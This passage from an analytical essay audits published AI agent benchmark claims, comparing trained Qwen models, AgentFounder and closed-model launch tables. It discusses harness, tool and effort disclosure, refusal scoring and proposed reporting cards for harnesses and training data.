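| The five columns from other benchmarks | 34.5 | 42.3 | 46.7 | 40.1 |
| The four benchmarks, weighted equally | 27.1 | 40.7 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

The trained Qwen3-8B shown here is the version with the highest published average. It leads only in the first row, where the researchers' own test has three-eighths of the weight. That test also accounts for about two-thirds of the 14.4 points that training added to the model's average.

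The paper's own test also favours the trained models because its main score is close to their training reward. If a model makes p tool calls and solves q of a question's n sub-questions, the score is 2q/(p + n). The training reward for a run with tool calls is 2q/(p + 1). Training therefore rewarded those models for avoiding unnecessary calls, while a closed model loses points for an extra call to check a result, even if its answer is right. Claude scored 56.1 and the trained Qwen3-8B scored 55.8 on the share of sub-questions solved, which ignores extra calls.

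ToolHop also resembles the training environments, although Ye and colleagues class it as outside them. Ye was also the first author of ToolHop, and its kind of multi-step question is one of the four kinds in the training set. Tau-bench is the least similar because the agent must converse with a customer, which the training never included. The best trained model scored 32.5 on it, behind GPT-4o at 37.4 and Claude at 50.2.

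The closed models had little help. Ye and colleagues describe using each model's built-in chat template, always choosing its most likely next token, and capping each reply at 1,024 tokens, or 8,192 for models in reasoning mode. They mention no worked examples or prompt tuning, and in describing the set-up they don't give the test prompt or say which cap each closed model had.

Claude's low score on RoTBench suggests a problem with the interface. On the questions without noise, Claude chose the right tool 34.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Claude has the highest scores in the table on ToolHop and tau-bench, so it is unlikely to be this bad at choosing tools. It may have answered in a form that the grader rejected, which its logs would show. If Claude had matched GPT-4o's scores on RoTBench, its published average would have been 50.6, well above every trained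 model's.

The comparison of each Qwen model before and after training is much better evidence:

| Part | Trained Qwen and closed models | Qwen before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Matched | Matched |
| Harness and prompt | Undisclosed | Matched |
| Training | Unmatched | The part under test |
| Teacher | Undisclosed for closed models | None |
| Budget | Undisclosed | Matched |
| Intervals | None reported | None reported |

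Ye and colleagues trained four Qwen models, two of them both with and without reasoning, using two reinforcement learning algorithms each, for a total of 12 runs. The average score rose in every run, by between 5.5 and 14.4 points. The tau-bench score also rose in every run, though the smallest gain was one point, equivalent to a single airline task. The runs share training questions and test tasks, so they aren't independent, but tau-bench is the benchmark least similar to the training data, and such a consistent gain on it is good evidence that some of the training carried over.

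The ablations support a narrower part of the method. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with four reward formulas that differed only in how they scored tool calls, and found that their own formula best balanced completing the task with avoiding wasted calls. They did not train the same model in another group's environments, so they can't show that their environments are better than others. They also tested the models on six general benchmarks before and after training, which is a useful check that the gain in tool use didn't weaken other abilities.

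The results still support the claim that training in these environments made small Qwen models better at using tools, including on tasks unlike the training ones. The 2.6-point lead over GPT-4o has no confidence interval, but one would hardly matter because a different choice of columns reverses the lead.

### A new training stage

*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba, adds a training stage before the usual fine-tuning on trajectories. In this stage, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base learns to predict about 300 billion more tokens of text about acting as an agent. Some of this text pairs a question with a plan and a first tool call, or with reasoning that leads to an answer. The rest is old trajectories rewritten so that each step becomes a choice among several options. Generating all this text requires no new tool calls, which keeps the cost down.

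The finished agent, AgentFounder-30B, appears in two tables covering ten benchmarks. A dagger marks each score that Su and colleagues took from an official source or earlier work. They preferred such scores where available and ran the remaining tests themselves. As a result, every score for a closed model is copied. On the five general search benchmarks, they ran only two competing models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. On the other five, they also ran a few tests of the open-weight models Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

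The rows they ran themselves use the same five tools: web search, a page reader, Google Scholar, a Python interpreter and a file parser. The appendix describes each tool's inputs and outputs; a search, for example, returns the top ten results. A second model summarises web pages for the agent, but the appendix doesn't name it. AgentFounder could make up to 128 tool calls per task. The copied scores may have come from agents with quite different tools and limits.

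In their conclusion, Su and colleagues write that AgentFounder "surpasses current closed-source models across 10 benchmarks". Their own tables contradict this:

| Benchmark | AgentFounder-30B | Best closed score in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 39.9 | 51.5 (OpenAI Deep Research) |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 43.3 | 58.1 (o3) |
| DeepResearch Bench | 47.9 | 49.7 (Gemini Deep Research) |
| WebWalkerQA | 71.9 | 71.7 (o3) |
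| GAIA, text questions only | 72.8 | 70.5 (o3) |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 73.0 | 69.0 (Kimi-Researcher) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 31.5 | 26.9 (two agents) |
| Frames | 89.6 | 84.0 (o3) |
| SEAL-0 | 43.9 | 36.0 (Kimi-Researcher) |
| Academic Browse | 75.3 | None |

The lead on GAIA amounts to two or three of its 103 text questions, and the lead on WebWalkerQA is 0.2 points. A corrected sentence would be:

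> AgentFounder-30B scored higher than the best closed-model result we found on six of ten benchmarks and lower on three, and we found no closed-model result for the tenth. We copied the closed models' scores from other reports, so their tools, harnesses and budgets may differ from ours.

The corrected sentence is longer and less exciting, but a later test with matched tools couldn't make it false.

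The evidence for the new training stage is better. Su and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen base model and their further-trained version on the same data and tested both. They repeated this with three fine-tuning sets, called SFT-A, SFT-B and SFT-C. These are the gains from adding the new stage, in points:

| Fine-tuning set | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
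| SFT-A | +4.5 | +5.8 | +5.8 | +6.9 |
| SFT-B | +11.3 | +7.7 | +1.0 | +4.5 |
| SFT-C | +14.3 | +7.6 | +2.9 | +1.0 |

All 12 differences are positive, and using three fine-tuning sets reduces the risk that the result depends on one of them. The size of the gain still varies with the set, which is an interaction. The headline scores use SFT-B, where the GAIA gain is one more question answered correctly.

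These results also put the gap in the main table into perspective. Qwen3-30B-A3B with tools scored 0.5 on BrowseComp, 39.4 points below AgentFounder. The base model reached 28.6 with only the SFT-B fine-tuning, and the new stage added the last 11.3 points. Most of the visible gap therefore comes from ordinary fine-tuning. (The Qwen model in the main table is a later release than the base model, so the subtraction is approximate.)

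| Part | AgentFounder and closed agents | With and without the new stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Undisclosed | Matched |
| Harness | Undisclosed | Matched |
| Starting model | Unmatched | Matched |
| Fine-tuning data | Unmatched | Matched |
| Total training text | Undisclosed | Unmatched |
| Teacher | Undisclosed | Same fine-tuning data; authors of the new text undisclosed |
| Budget | Undisclosed | Matched |
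| Intervals | None reported | None reported |

The important entry in the second column is the amount of training text. The version with the new stage saw about 300 billion more tokens than the version without it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole stage, not of its agent-like content alone. The model might also have improved after training on 300 billion tokens of recent web pages without tool calls. A third version, trained on the same amount of ordinary text and then fine-tuned identically, would separate the effect of the agent-like content from that of the extra training. Su and colleagues ran several ablations with 50 billion tokens, so a control of that size would have taken about as much compute as one of those.

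Su and colleagues compared two kinds of agent text at equal size. They trained two versions of the model on 50 billion tokens each, one using only the plans and reasoning and the other also using the rewritten trajectories. Including the trajectories left the BrowseComp score unchanged, raised BrowseComp-ZH by 3.1 points and lowered GAIA by 2.9. They attribute the fall on GAIA to normal variation between tests, which is reasonable because 2.9 points is three questions. But their evidence for splitting the new stage into two steps includes a 2.9-point rise on GAIA, which should be treated as normal variation too.

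The paper contains another hint of how much scores vary. Two models in different ablations both had a single step of training on about 50 billion tokens of the mixed text, followed by SFT-A, but they scored 34.3 and 40.1 on BrowseComp-ZH. If their training was the same, this 5.8-point difference arose by chance, and it is as large as the gain from the new stage on that benchmark with SFT-A.

The larger gains on BrowseComp, of 11 and 14 points, are harder to dismiss. With 1,266 questions and the 20% disagreement assumed in earlier examples, the standard error of a paired gap is about 1.3 points, so these gains are far larger than chance variation in the test itself would explain. The results support the conclusion that adding this stage improved a 30-billion-parameter search agent, most clearly on BrowseComp, but they don't show whether the agent-like content caused the improvement.

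### A current launch table

Companies that release closed models also publish results tables, and the labels and footnotes often determine what a score means. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, against about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

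The labels "with tools" and "high effort" leave out which tools the models had, the number of tokens and the harness. A reader should look for these in the notes, and check that the notes cover the competitors' rows too. The 20-point lead on the Remote Labor Index supports a claim about the models only if all three ran in the same harness with comparable effort.

Results for the previous generation show how much such labels matter. In June, R&D World (2026) compiled a table from Anthropic's system cards, the reports published with its models, and OpenAI's launch materials for GPT-5.5. On BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as a team of agents, while GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%. Opus 4.8 therefore trails by 0.1 points or leads by 4.1, depending on which of its scores a reader uses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5's score of 83.4% is labeled "with Codex CLI", which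 is OpenAI's harness. Fable 5's 84.3% is less than a point higher, so a small harness effect could account for the lead.

Tools also changed the gaps between models on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Mythos 5 led GPT-5.5 by 17.6 points without tools and by 12.3 with them. It led the earlier Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools but trailed it by 0.2 with them.

Independent testers sometimes report the effort data that a published table omits. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites measurements from Artificial Analysis, which ranked Fable 5.2 first on its combined index. The model wrote 275 million tokens across nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for competing systems, and averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. The ranking is still correct for anyone who wants the highest score at any price, but a comparison at equal cost could have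 a different winner.

Developers can misreport the effort level even for their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally said that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at "max" effort, but the company corrected this to "high" two days after publication. The correction shows that the highest setting isn't always the best, and it raises the question of whether the competing models were also tested at several settings.

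A row labeled with one model's name can include results from a second model. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked some requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, when Fable 5 refused a task, evaluators could retry it with Claude Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Artificial Analysis recorded Opus 4.8 taking over on about 8% of the tasks in its index. If every task has equal weight, choosing to retry refused tasks instead of counting them as failures can raise the score by up to about 8 points, which is more than many of the gaps between models in tables published at launch.

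Anthropic states that its November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. If the rest of the set-up matched, a difference between their scores would therefore reflect the safeguards or chance. A reader should check which of the two a row refers to and how the evaluators scored refusals.

### The Harness Card

Much of this detective work would be unnecessary if authors published the settings in a standard form. Zhang and colleagues, in their argument for disclosing the harness, propose a "Harness Card" with seven layers. They filled one in for the full harness from their own experiment:

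| Layer | What to disclose | Their full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its file and network access, and its step and time limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | The tools, how the harness describes and selects them, and the form of error messages | Only tools relevant to the task, with short descriptions and structured errors |
| Context | The limit on the history, and how the harness shortens, orders and searches it | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, search over earlier steps |
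| Scheduling | The rules for retrying, delegating, going back and stopping | Three attempts with growing delays, return to one of up to three earlier states |
| Observability | What the logs record, and whether others can audit failures | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | How the harness parses and checks the model's output | Self-checks, validation of all output, detection of anomalies |
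| Governance | Permissions, handling of secrets, and points where a person must approve an action | A list of allowed actions |

The card is meant to make the settings visible without requiring everyone to use the same ones. A reader can compare two cards to see which layers differ and could explain a gap. For example, the minimal harness in the same experiment allowed a history of 200,000 tokens and never shortened it, while the full harness limited it to 32,000. A reader would not see that difference if the results were labelled only "GLM-5.1".

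However, none of the card's layers has a field for the model's effort setting, its temperature or the company that serves it, although the effort setting alone moved GPT-OSS-20B's score by 21 points on BrowseComp-Plus. Zhang and colleagues list some model settings in a separate table, but it would be safer to add them to the card, along with the dated version of the model and the grader. A card also can't show that a harness worked as described, so it needs published logs to back it up.

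For studies that test several models in several harnesses, Zhang and colleagues recommend a few statistics to report with the scores. One is partial eta squared, which measures the interaction against chance variation:

η²ₚ = interaction / (interaction + rerun)

In Zhang and colleagues' own grid, the sum of squares is 32.6 for the interaction and 3.0 for the reruns, so the statistic is 32.6 / (32.6 + 3.0) = 0.92. The interaction explains only 9% of the total variation in scores, but a reader could easily take 0.92 to mean that it explains 92%. The statistic is high because the reruns hardly differed. Zhang and colleagues warn that it tends to be too high in small grids and should be reported with an interval and a count of ranking reversals. Publishing every cell of the grid is simpler and lets readers calculate any of these statistics.

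Zhang and colleagues also propose three measurements from the logs: how often an agent recovers within a set number of steps after an error, how much task-relevant material remains in its history, and how many steps pass before a problem appears in the model's input. These could help explain why one harness does better, but they have not yet calculated them for their own experiment.

### A matching record for training data

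The Harness Card doesn't cover training, which is often what an open agent's makers claim to have improved. A similar record for training data could have the fields below. The entries come from the two papers audited above:

| Field | Ye and colleagues | Su and colleagues, new stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
| Source of the tasks or text | Questions written by hand, with tools built with GPT-4o's help | Web pages, Wikipedia, records of tool use, discarded trajectories |
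| Teacher | None, since each model learned from its own attempts | Language models, names undisclosed |
| Tools in the training runs | Local Python functions, 9.4 per question on average | No new calls, but some records of earlier ones |
| Amount | 2,215 questions, three passes | About 300 billion tokens |
| Quality control | Automatic checks on tool replies | A language model rejects doubtful examples |
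| Overlap with the tests | None between their own training and test questions; otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Repeated training runs | None reported | None reported |

The record should give the amount of training data in both examples and tokens. It should also name the exact releases of the starting model and the teacher, and the harness that recorded any trajectories. The fine-tuning stage that follows should have a separate record, since a change in either stage could explain a gain.

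The quality control field should include an error rate, if the authors measured one. Su and colleagues found that about half of their planning examples were sound before filtering. The filter removed 43.5% of the examples, and 82% of the rest were sound. A group that wanted to repeat the work with a stricter filter would then know that nearly a fifth of its starting examples were flawed.

A group comparing two open agents can fill in a record for each and use the rows that differ to decide which further training runs it needs. For a closed model, nearly every field will be "undisclosed", but the record should still appear beside the model's score so that readers don't mistake missing information for a match.
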